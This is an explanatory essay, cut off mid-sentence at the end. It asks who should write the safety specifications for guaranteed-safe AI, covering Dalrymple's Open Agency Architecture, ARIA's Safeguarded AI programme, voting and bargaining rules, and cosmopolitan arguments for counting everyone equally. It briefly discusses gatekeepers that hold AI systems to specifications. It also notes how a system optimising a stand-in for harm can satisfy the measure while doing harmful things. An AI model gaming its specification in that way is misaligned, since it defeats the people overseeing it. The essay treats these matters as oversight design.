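# Individuals, nations or organizations as the parties who specify safe AI for the world

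## What a safety specification is and what it means to have a seat

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to building AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their behaviour, such as a proof that the chance of a system causing a defined kind of damage stays below a stated figure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They were responding to current practice, in which developers mostly check AI systems by running tests and asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests can reveal a fault, but a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet a higher standard, and Dalrymple and colleagues want one at least as strict for AI systems that could do comparable damage.

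Proposals to guarantee that an AI system is safe rely on a safety specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not bring about, often with a maximum tolerated probability. If the system runs one warehouse, the owner can write the specification. But some proposals, including Dalrymple's earlier Open Agency Architecture, are for systems whose effects would reach everyone, and it is much less obvious who should write the specification for those. The usual candidates are every individual human, the world's states, and private organizations such as firms and campaign groups.

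The British research funding agency ARIA has put £59 million into the approach, according to its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Its programme first sought a worldwide consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper", a component that holds another AI system to agreed specifications. By May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, had judged in *Safeguarded AI* that such a consensus was less likely to come in time, and she had turned the work towards making society more resilient, starting with secure software. She kept open the question of how a specification could be legitimate to the people it affects.

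### The three components

The specification works with two other components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs would affect its environment. The verifier is the procedure that shows how far the system meets the specification, given the world model.

One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. Verification then shows whether the risk of harmful use for a given sequence stays under a conservative bound.

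The proof holds only "given the world model", and the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the probability of a model error is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification inside the model will meet it in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and n at a thousand, that bound is about 0.999, which leaves a probability of about one in a thousand that the proof does not cover.

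The experts who build the world model also settle part of the agenda before anyone votes, because the specification can only cover what the model describes in enough detail. If the model does not include fish, for example, a fishing community cannot get a clause about fish stocks.

The broader a safety specification is, the more there is to agree on. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. Most people would probably leave a level 3 rule about DNA orders to specialists, but they seem very unlikely to do the same with a level 7 specification.

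### One specification, taken apart

Dalrymple (2024), in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, gives a compact example, which he offers as an illustration and not as a proposed standard. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big[\exists v\in V:\ \mathrm{Harmed}(v,\mathrm{AI},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v,\mathrm{Nothing},\omega)\Big]<10^{-4}$$

Here ω is one way that all the unknowns, such as the weather, equipment failures and people's actions, might turn out. For each ω, the test runs the world model twice, once with the AI system in control and once with the system doing nothing. That ω counts as a failure if anyone in the set V comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The system passes if the total probability of failures is below 1 in 10,000.

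Somebody has to define the predicate "Harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the word is vague in borderline cases, where people disagree about whether someone has been harmed. A later edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* uses "Injured" as its example, a word that in its ordinary sense excludes the loss of a job or of privacy. If harm is replaced with an easily measured stand-in, a system that optimises hard against that measure may satisfy it while doing things that everyone would call harmful.

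Defining harm by comparison with doing nothing is also a choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened must clash with basic intuitions in some cases. Some comparison with what would have happened otherwise therefore seems necessary, but that leaves open which comparison to use. Under Dalrymple's formula, a hospital system that leaves a patient to die when it could easily have saved him has harmed nobody, since he would also have died had the system done nothing.

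The formula also doesn't allow trade-offs. A self-driving fleet might halve a country's road deaths but change who dies. It would fail by a wide margin, because some of the people who still die would have lived without the fleet. Some people will think that result is right because they believe nobody may kill one person to save two. Others will find it perverse and want a limit on total deaths.

V is the set of people whose harm counts. It could include only the residents of the countries that signed, everyone alive, or everyone alive and people not yet born.

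The figure of 1 in 10,000 is as much a judgement as the rest, although it looks like the technical part. It has no unit of time. If it applies to a one-day deployment that the operator renews daily for ten years, the chance that somebody comes to harm is about 31 per cent (treating the days as independent). The formula also counts an outcome as a single failure whether it harms one person or a million. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation often use societal risk curves, which plot the frequency of accidents against the number of people they kill. ARIA has asked researchers how a society might arrive at such curves for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that no societally accepted tolerance for AI risk exists yet, and that AI's promoters have filled the gap with arms-race logic and thresholds nobody can verify.

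A verifier can show whether a system meets a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but it can't show which limit people ought to demand. Facts bear on that choice, and if no system could meet the stricter limit, the parties would want to know that before insisting on it. They would still have to decide whether to go without such a system or accept more risk.

### Parties, seats and weights

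A party to that decision is a person, state or organization whose own preferences enter into it. A representative speaks for one or more parties without being one. The two are easy to confuse with a government delegate. If the delegate presents the government's policy, the state is the party. If the delegate reports what citizens want, and the decision rule uses those preferences, the citizens are the parties and the state is their representative.

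A seat is a recognised place in the decision. It may carry a right to speak, a vote or a veto, and the term is vague unless those powers are specified. How long the seat lasts also matters. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) describes a process in which stakeholders would keep adjusting the specification as needs change, and a seat in that process would be worth much more than a seat at a single founding conference.

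Vetoes also vary in strength. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options a society consents to, including one that gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. Under this rule, a group with 20 per cent of the voters can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, provided that set makes up more than 80 per cent of the options. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that a proportional veto is the largest a rule can give groups without sometimes eliminating every option.

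Weight is how much one party's vote or preference counts against another's. Equal weight is not neutral, because it depends on what one counts. If a state of a billion people and a state of ten thousand each get one vote, a citizen of the small state has, in effect, 100,000 times the say of a citizen of the large one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting and weighting by population among several methods that encode different normative priorities, and either choice needs a defence. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the weights settled democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. That is reasonable, but someone must then decide who sits on the council.

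### Counting, deciding and speaking

Dalrymple's formula helps to distinguish three questions that people arguing about seats often confuse: whose interests count, who decides, and who speaks for whom. The people whose interests count are those in V, and an infant can be in V without voting on the specification. The people who decide are those who choose who is in V, define harm and set the tolerated probability.

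Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" for everyone an AI system affects, including the general public. They accept that advocacy groups, civil-society organizations (non-profit bodies independent of government) or regulators might represent the public, since few of those affected are experts in machine learning. Both positions are defensible, but someone could accept the first and still doubt that any existing campaign group speaks for the whole public.

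The difference is clearest with states. A government may cast a vote on behalf of millions of residents who never chose it. It claims to speak for them, but it decides whether their interests count in the vote. Giving individuals equal votes would not fully solve this problem, because a majority could still adopt a specification whose V leaves out a minority. Someone who cares about equal treatment therefore has to look at the content of the specification as well as who agreed to it.

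There are three main ways of seating the parties:

- Every human being is a party with equal weight, because each person's interests count the same whatever that person's country, wealth or power.
- States are the parties, because they already make treaties and can enforce rules on their own territory.
- Firms and civil-society organizations have seats of their own, beside people or states, because they build the systems or speak up for interests that governments neglect.

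A fourth view is that seats should go to whoever has the power to make the agreement succeed or fail, whether a government or a company.

### Votes and bargains

Parties with a seat still need a rule for combining their preferences into one specification. Voting rules are one candidate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the field they belong to, social choice theory, which is the mathematical study of how differing individual preferences combine into collective decisions. ARIA's call names bargaining solutions as another candidate for cases where the parties' differences are irreconcilable.

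A voting rule takes each party's choice or ranking of the options, applies any weights, and returns a winner. A bargaining solution needs more information: the outcomes the parties could agree on, how much each party values each outcome, and each party's fallback, which is what that party gets if there is no agreement. It excludes every outcome that would leave some party worse off than its fallback, then selects one of the rest by a rule about the parties' gains. Solutions differ in how they balance a large gain for one party against small gains for others.

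Suppose three countries must choose between tolerated probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a shared power-grid controller. Two slightly prefer the looser figure because it is cheaper. The third has fragile hospitals on the grid and would rather have no controller than accept the looser figure. A majority vote gives 1 in 1,000. A bargaining solution cannot give that result, because the third country would do better to walk away. It gives 1 in 10,000 instead, if the other two still prefer that to having no controller.

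Suppose instead that without an agreement the two countries will go ahead with a controller that has no bound at all, and the third cannot disconnect from the grid. The third country's fallback is now terrible, so 1 in 1,000 is again a possible result, even though nobody's view of the risk has changed. A party that can live comfortably without an agreement therefore tends to get more out of one.

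A fallback is different from a minimum that a party announces. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies groups in which each member has its own threshold of acceptability, and looks for a lottery over the options that every member can accept, or proof that none exists. The paper deliberately does not consider whether members misreport their thresholds. Misreporting would be hard to ignore in a negotiation over a worldwide specification, since a party that overstates its minimum can shift the result in its favor. Fallbacks are somewhat harder to fake, because outsiders can partly check what a country or firm would do on its own.

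The requirement that nobody end up below their fallback is far harder to meet when the parties are eight billion people than when they are three countries. Somebody would almost certainly do better with no agreement, and on a strict reading that one person could block every outcome. Dong and colleagues also examine a less demanding test, in which an option needs the approval of a fixed share of the voters. They suggest that some settings call for 90 per cent, while 40 may be enough in others.

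## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals say about the parties

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture uses a bargain to choose what a powerful AI system will do and a vote to decide whether to switch it on. He published the plan in 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and presented it as an early draft. The system would have to help end what he calls the acute risk period, roughly the years in which someone might build an AI that destroys humanity, without itself causing a catastrophe. Nobody on Earth could opt out of its effects. Dalrymple calls the people whose wishes it should follow "stakeholders", but he doesn't define the word in the draft.

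### From a wish to a working system

An AI tool would first help "human representatives" agree on an agenda of principles and outcomes that are open to negotiation. Other AI services, the modellers, would build the world model from real-world data while people check their work. A version-control system, like those programmers use to track changes in code, would record which stakeholders had reviewed each part of the model, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Stakeholders would therefore have a say about facts as well as aims. This would partly prevent the modelling experts from deciding the agenda alone, at least for stakeholders who can follow the mathematics or know someone they trust who can.

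AI services called elicitors then help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. If a town below a dam wants no more floods, an elicitor might help the townspeople specify that the river must stay below four metres at the bridge with a stated probability. Other elicitors would then look for a future that meets this condition but that the town would hate, such as one in which the reservoir takes all the water and the river runs dry. The town would presumably add a condition for minimum flow. If the modellers later revised their model of the river, somebody would have to adapt both conditions to match.

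Once the wishes are in formal language, a training process looks for policies (rules for what the system does in each situation) that score well under various weightings of those wishes. A bargaining solver then calculates each policy's utility to each stakeholder and selects a "Pareto-optimal" bargain, which means no other available policy could make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off.

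Pareto optimality alone does not settle much. Say the town and the farmers upstream are the only stakeholders, and the solver has three policies for the dam, with these gains over having no agreement:

| Policy | Town's gain | Farmers' gain | Product of the gains | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Both sides do better under policy B than under policy C, which rules out C. Policies A and B are both Pareto-optimal. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, selects A, while a rule that maximises the smallest gain selects B. Dalrymple did not specify which bargaining solution he wanted.

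He did allow the solver to choose at random between policies, using a public source of random numbers that anyone can check. A lottery can help when each policy badly disappoints somebody. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* gives the example of sending 90 per cent of a service's traffic to a capable but risky AI model and the rest to a very robust one, which might meet every stakeholder's limit on risk when neither model alone would. That paper's method is also easier for stakeholders, who only have to accept or reject each proposal, whereas Dalrymple's solver requires a utility for every stakeholder under every policy.

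In the last step before deployment, stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide whether the bargain is ready. Dalrymple suggests they decide by a weighted majority vote, or by any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

A minority has some protection in the solver, since a bargaining solution should leave no party below its fallback. But if the townspeople think the elicitors misunderstood them and the solver is using the wrong utilities for them, they can only object in the review, where the majority can outvote them. A majority that is comfortable with the status quo can also delay a system that others badly need. A weighted majority may replace the voting rule, but somebody has to set the weights first.

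Dalrymple mentions a "founding coalition" that might limit the main policy's term to some number of decades. That is a large decision, but he doesn't say how the coalition's members relate to the stakeholders. In March 2024 he added a note saying that his programme thesis at ARIA had made the draft largely outdated. He had stopped using Open Agency Architecture as a proper name, though he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture in the general sense.

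### Who the stakeholders would be

Dalrymple could leave the stakeholders vague partly because he wanted to put very little ethics into the specification. He looked for a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. He was not aiming for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), relay his analogy of a listener who keeps the volume below 80 decibels and can be confident that the music will not damage their hearing, without understanding music at all. People with opposite tastes in music could therefore agree on the same limit.

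The analogy works better for prohibitions than for the system's main task. Kolly and Segerie explain that some of the formal wishes would describe the "pivotal process", the large intervention that ends the acute risk period. They give nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as examples of options stakeholders might choose between. Governments are very unlikely to treat that choice as a technical detail.

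People can disagree about prohibitions too. Dalrymple hoped to define many prohibitions as rules against crossing boundaries, including the boundary between a person's body and the rest of the world. He expected that such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. Someone with a tumour may therefore object to a rule that may appeal to a healthy person worried about AI interfering with human bodies.

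One of Kolly and Segerie's main criticisms of the plan concerns its political bargain. They ask who the stakeholders would be, possibly countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and future people. They also ask how anyone would represent these groups, how much weight each would get, and how to evaluate each one's gains and losses in every scenario. They hope that most stakeholders would put human survival first and that deliberate fault-finding would expose harmful demands, but they are unsure how robust the result would be.

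The candidates on the list overlap. A Catholic engineer at a Brazilian oil company belongs to a country, a religion, a company and a generation. If all four were parties to the bargain, her preferences could be counted four times, while those of a stateless person with no religion or employer might be counted once. People who do not exist yet cannot answer questions about their preferences, so they would need representatives whom they had no part in choosing.

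Evaluating gains is also difficult because, under some bargaining solutions, whoever sets the scales can change the outcome without altering anybody's preferences or formal weight. In the dam example, suppose someone decides that the town has been reporting its gains on an inflated scale and divides them all by ten. Policy A now gives the town 1 and policy B gives it 0.6, while the farmers' gains stay the same. The product rule still picks A (3 against 2.4), but the smallest-gain rule switches from B to A. The product rule avoids this problem but still needs a fallback for each party.

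Dalrymple proofread Kolly and Segerie's article and wrote much of its annex, where he concedes that imposing the architecture would not be enough. Someone would also have to say "something substantive" about which stakeholders get high bargaining power. He gives citizens' assemblies (groups chosen by lot to resemble a population) and elected representatives as examples. In either case, a small number of people would bargain for a very large number. The phrase "high bargaining power" also implies that other stakeholders would have less.

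The rest of the annex is more specific about companies and countries. Dalrymple thought decision-makers would find it easier to join a coalition than to race each other if the result was better for everyone than the status quo. His argument depends on their believing that even the winner would run a real risk of catastrophe. He compared the project to the International Space Station, with many companies and countries contributing parts. His roadmap called for commitments from AI laboratories in late 2024 or 2025 and an international consortium by 2029. It lists a worked-out bargaining mechanism among the things needed to win over the laboratories, but has no step for choosing the stakeholders. If events had followed that order, the laboratories would have been involved well before any citizens' assembly and would probably have had views on who else should join.

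In the discussion under Dalrymple's draft, a commenter with a similar design had also thought about the social decision system, but left it out of the proposal as less important than first solving alignment. That order has some merit, since a perfectly fair bargain between the parties is useless if nobody can make the system follow it. But the parties would also have to agree to the technical approach, and they may want to be asked before it is finished.

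### Every human being, or humanity at large

Neither Dalrymple's draft nor Kolly and Segerie's account of it includes every human being as a stakeholder, though nothing in the draft rules this out. In principle, the solver could handle eight billion stakeholders as easily as eight, leaving aside the enormous effort of finding out what each of them wants. But the draft's proposal would work just as well, formally, with a handful of governments.

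Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI uses the phrase "humanity at large" for those whom AI systems should serve. The phrase recurs several times in the programme's call for proposals on "sociotechnical integration", issued that October. Under the earlier distinction between whose interests count and who decides, the phrase settles only whose interests count, since a board of seven well-meaning experts or a world parliament could try to serve humanity at large.

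Dalrymple's programme thesis proposed funding one British institution to do the programme's machine-learning work, and preferred that a diverse board control decisions to publish or release the results. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity substantially exceed the risks. The thesis also called for "diverse groups of stakeholders" to deliberate about acceptable risks, and for a separate strand of research to develop ways to make go/no-go decisions about each new deployment, release or publication. It is unclear how the board's judgement would combine with the stakeholders'. Dalrymple described a substantial risk that a method for making AI obey arbitrary specifications might be used with specifications that do not adequately reflect everyone affected, and he included the sociotechnical work to reduce that risk.

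The October 2024 call offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's £59 million, for two to six teams over at most 18 months. A second phase worth £1 million, to evaluate the effects on society, was due to open around late 2026. Dalrymple's call invited economists, lawyers, political scientists and others to work on several problems, of which two concern the parties directly:

- which tools or processes best allow representative input and collective deliberation about specifications and risk thresholds
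- which voting or bargaining methods best handle irreconcilable differences in the stakeholders' goals and tolerance of risk.

"Representative input" suggests that a sample or a set of delegates would do. The call's long-term vision is a platform on which different actors could check that AI systems comply with "internationally agreed norms", which sounds more like a treaty between states than a worldwide poll. The call doesn't commit ARIA to either one, and researchers were free to propose something else. (Most of the work had to take place in Britain, and benefit to the UK was one of six criteria for funding. That is normal for a national agency, but it does mean that the research on how to include humanity began mostly in one country.)

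For a broader discussion, the call refers applicants to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 research agenda by Critch and Krueger. ARCHES sorts problems by whether one or several human stakeholders delegate a task to one or several AI systems. An AI system with a worldwide specification would fall under several stakeholders and one system. The classification helps show that aligning an AI system with one person does not resolve disagreement among stakeholders, but it applies equally well whether the stakeholders are people, firms or states.

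### What the funded teams have produced

Dalrymple's programme chose six teams, the maximum. Markus Brill leads "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", the project whose title is closest to the question of parties. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on deliberative specifications and their infrastructure. The other teams work on AI that follows the law (Cullen O'Keefe), better formal models of society (Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe), governance of organisations that develop advanced AI (Alex Petropoulos), and ways to verify safety without exposing private information (Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang).

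Brill's team aims to use social choice theory to build a framework for combining people's safety specifications, which could feed into a gatekeeper. Brill and two other members, Niclas Boehmer and Wesley Holliday, co-wrote the paper by Dong and colleagues on collective consent, which treats individuals as voters. Each voter reports how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. The method returns a set of options that society consents to, which may be empty, and leaves the choice among them for later. This would suit a gatekeeper rather well. The operators of an automated power grid, one of the paper's examples, need to know which actions the system may take without asking a human, and several may be fine.

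Dong and colleagues look for rules that exclude an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better option is available. They found that the standard proportional veto was poorly suited to this. In one example, almost every voter approved almost every option, but the rule selected a single option that nobody approved. The version described earlier therefore lets people block only what they themselves find unacceptable.

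They also describe a game in which every voter has a budget to spend on blocking options. Changing the budgets and prices produces a family of rules, and they favour one that makes it easier for a minority to block an unpopular option than a popular one. They require their rules to be accountable, so that for each excluded option someone can identify the voters or the better options responsible. That seems particularly valuable for a safety specification, because people will want to know why they can't have a system they were counting on.

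The paper tests its rules on five datasets covering political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. Rules that violate one of the three principles in theory also violated it in the data. This is good evidence that the principles matter in practice, but much weaker evidence about a worldwide agreement, where voters may have strong reasons to misreport their preferences and many have never heard of the options.

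The mathematics takes a finite set of voters as given. For the simplest rules, which have a fixed approval threshold, Dong and colleagues assume "anonymity", meaning that swapping two voters' identities must not change the result. This formalizes moral equality among the people who have a vote. But if the 193 member states of the United Nations were the voters, the same condition would give China and Tuvalu equal power. Dong and colleagues say that the legitimacy of the result rests on how well it respects the input of those it affects, so they would presumably want a wide electorate, though none of the paper's theorems depend on one.

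Boehmer also co-wrote the paper by Bachmann and colleagues. Its broad definition of stakeholders comes closer to including every human being than anything in Dalrymple's draft, and its proposals do not depend on national or other borders. Bachmann and colleagues want collective decisions at every stage of development, starting with whether to build an AI system for the purpose. Dalrymple's stakeholders get a comparable choice only in the final review, after others have spent years and a great deal of money on the system, when it is often hard to say no. Bachmann and colleagues also admit that their formal methods cannot identify marginalised stakeholders or give them power, so institutions would have to do both.

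### How the programme changed

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. Paying a dedicated team to develop them therefore seemed much less valuable, and he expected the programme would probably select none of the applicants. The programme moved the £18 million into its mathematical tools.

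ARIA then changed the programme's applications too. It had meant to show that AI with guarantees could manage physical systems such as energy networks, but it dropped the planned second round of that work and chose cybersecurity instead. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. The programme has since put £22 million into eight projects on proving that software and hardware are secure, more than six times what it set aside for the first phase of sociotechnical work.

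These projects need much less agreement about who the parties should be. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections such as those between parts of a power grid. The grid's operator and its regulator can probably decide what the firewall must do, and few people in other countries would expect a say in it.

The question of the parties is still on the programme's list. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann still wanted processes for diverse stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks, and bargaining solutions that work with incomplete information about their preferences. If that work succeeds, she wrote, the specifications will reflect something close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection". "Affected publics" is more specific than "humanity at large" because it ties a person's claim to how the system affects them. For a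 firewall, that might mean one electricity company's customers, while for the system in Dalrymple's 2022 draft it would mean everyone.

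## The case for counting every person equally

Since the system in Dalrymple's 2022 draft would have affected everyone on Earth, it is natural to think that everyone on Earth should have had an equal part in specifying it. Philosophers worked out most of the argument for this long before anyone worried about AI:

1. Individual people are what ultimately matters morally, and they matter equally.
2. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
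3. A worldwide AI specification would affect everyone.
4. Everyone should therefore have an equal say in it.

The premises imply that everyone should have a say, but not that everyone should have an equal say. Many philosophers who believe that people matter equally don't want a world vote.

### Persons before states

Moral cosmopolitanism is the belief that people everywhere matter equally. The philosopher Thomas Pogge's definition has three parts (Mikalsen 2019). Individualism means that the ultimate units of concern are human beings, so families, nations and states matter only through their members. Universality means that every living human has this status equally. Generality means that everyone has to respect this status, not only a person's relatives or compatriots.

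Cosmopolitans often argue that nobody chooses the country they are born in, so it seems unfair for nationality to decide how much a person's interests count. *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (Tan, 2005) describes people as entitled to equal consideration regardless of such contingencies. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment already join countries in one scheme of cooperation, so the principles of justice that John Rawls designed for a single society should apply across borders. Critics replied that trade does not connect countries closely enough to justify this. An AI system that runs under one specification everywhere would connect them much more closely than trade does.

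### A say for those affected

The second premise is called the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about the value of democracy, that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are exposed to forces they can hardly control. Fung and Gray contrast the principle with theories that start from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory, which offer no democratic remedy to someone harmed by a foreign government's decision.

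The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply, because who is affected can depend on the result. Suppose a country votes on whether its AI system may spray particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate. If the vote fails, nobody abroad notices anything, and foreigners seem to have had no claim to take part. If it passes, farmers on another continent may lose their rain. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, concluded that the principle must cover everyone a decision might possibly affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything.

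Critics take that conclusion as a reason to drop the principle, since it was supposed to help draw the boundaries between electorates and instead removes them. This is much less of a problem for a worldwide specification, where even a narrow reading of the principle includes everyone.

The third premise is much stronger for a system that nobody can opt out of than for a rule about DNA orders. It also applies to a decision not to build such a system, if the system would have prevented a catastrophe.

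"Everyone" might also include people who do not exist yet. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that present decisions can affect people who will live several generations from now, so on his view leaving them out does not breach the principle. One argument for such a claim is that different decisions lead to different people being born, who would not have existed otherwise. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks a ruined planet is bad for the people who inherit it.

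### From equal concern to an equal vote

Cosmopolitans can care equally about everyone and still reject a world vote, just as a doctor in an emergency ward can care equally about every patient without letting them vote on whom to treat first. Pogge rejected such a vote, and in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992) he recommended spreading authority over nested territorial units so that no single level of government would hold all of it. Mikalsen sees no necessary conflict between moral cosmopolitanism and a legal order of sovereign states.

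Steinhoff reports in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'* that Pogge rejects as a "non-starter" the idea that each person owes every other person equal respect and concern. A mother may put her own child first. Pogge instead applies his cosmopolitanism to social institutions, and Steinhoff argues that this version fails for much the same reasons. Even if Steinhoff is right, impartiality is easier to defend for a worldwide specification, because people writing a rule for the whole world can't justify favouritism the way a mother can.

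Equal concern for people's interests does not justify giving them a vote without a further premise about who is a good judge of those interests. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl held that all human beings have equal intrinsic worth, which requires equal consideration of their interests. To this he added that adults should normally be the judges of their own interests. Together these premises give ordinary people a claim to take part in decisions even when a board of well-meaning, capable experts promises to look after them.

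Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, reject the case for giving some people extra votes because they know more. John Stuart Mill made that case for educated people, and someone could make it for AI engineers. They argue that technical knowledge helps people judge whether a policy will work, but gives them no right to represent other people's interests and no special understanding of those interests. Experts can have their influence by persuading voters. This seems right for a safety specification, where an engineer may know far better than a fisherman how likely a failure is, but not how much risk the fisherman should accept.

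An equal vote is favored partly because it is the default. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* notes that political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. Anyone who wants unequal weights has to give a reason that the people with less weight could accept. Superior knowledge is a poor reason, but having more at stake may be a better one.

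### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed basing a superintelligent system's goal on the predicted wishes of every living person, without holding a vote. The system would model each person's mind and predict what that person would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up alongside other people. It would act where these predicted wishes agree and leave options open where they do not.

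Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, and someone who hands him box A has not really helped him.

Yudkowsky's method takes into account how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He suggested that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might balance a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Later in the same essay he treated these rules as only guesses about a world people might like to live in, because he intended the procedure only as a starting point, mainly for finding out what humanity would want to replace it with.

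Yudkowsky's reason for including everyone is different from Pogge's. He thought that the programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. To support this, he imagined al-Qaeda members who were careful enough to build such a system. It would be useless for an outsider to advise them to use American values, since they would never do it. The outsider would want them to doubt their own wisdom and include the whole world, and would want the same from an American programmer. The argument does not rely on a theory of moral worth, but it does require people to be willing to follow the advice they would give an enemy.

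Including everyone may also stop people from fighting over the system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, calls it a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out. A commenter on that page disagrees, because a rich person might propose weights based on current influence, and a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and so seem unlikely to discourage them from fighting.

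Arbital has a stronger argument about who could be added later. If people would decide on reflection that animals or the dead deserve weight, those groups can gain it through people's extrapolated wishes. But Arbital also argues that animals and the dead cannot withdraw political support from the project. Neither can young children or uncontacted tribes, whom Arbital includes mostly because ignoring powerless living people would be unfair. A cosmopolitan would probably have started with that reason and left out political support.

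Arbital also suggests a limit on this equality, because most of humanity might, even on reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. The project's contributors would approve or reject the result through their own extrapolated wishes, weighted by how much they contributed. If they rejected it, the system would try again without the parts of people's predicted wills that would disregard everyone else if given the power. This may well be wise, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

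Someone also has to decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person, how much agreement is enough, and whether anyone may inspect the result before the system acts. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choices would make a large difference. He considered a "Last Judge" who could only approve the result or stop it.

A person in this scheme is a party in only a limited sense, because her predicted wishes would count but she could not dispute the prediction. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their considered wishes. Until then, the system would judge their interests for them, which would violate Dahl's premise in all but special cases.

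### Russell's billions of preference models

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also wants AI systems to take account of each person separately, and is not trying to find one set of values that all of humanity shares. *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, reprints a passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) in which he proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while remaining uncertain about the answer. In principle, there could be billions of these predictive models, one for each person on Earth.

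The models do not determine what to do when people want incompatible things. In his reply to Gardels, Russell gives the example of a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utility. If an action affected only people in China, or only Americans, the AI would follow that group's preferences. An action that affects both groups requires trade-offs, whoever makes the decision.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists combining many people's preferences as an open research problem. Some people have evil preferences, and some want "positional goods", such as being richer than the neighbours, which not everyone can have. There is also no agreed way to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's.

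The last problem makes it unclear what it means to count people equally. Suppose Ana and Ben would each gain 2 units of welfare from a strict limit on delivery drones, and Carla would gain 5 from a loose one. Adding up the gains favours the loose limit, by 5 to 4. If the machine first rescales everyone's preferences so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0, the strict limit wins by 2 to 1. The first method counts every unit of welfare equally, while the second gives every person the same influence. When Russell gives the example of a sum, he does not say how to put people on a common scale.

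Evil preferences can turn an apparently equal rule into a dangerous one. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this in a bargaining scheme whose fallback is to make a randomly chosen person dictator. Everyone has the same chance, which sounds perfectly fair. Now suppose that 1 per cent of people would use the position to make everyone else's life hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. If any other dictator would bring about the good outcome, everyone else's expected value with no agreement is

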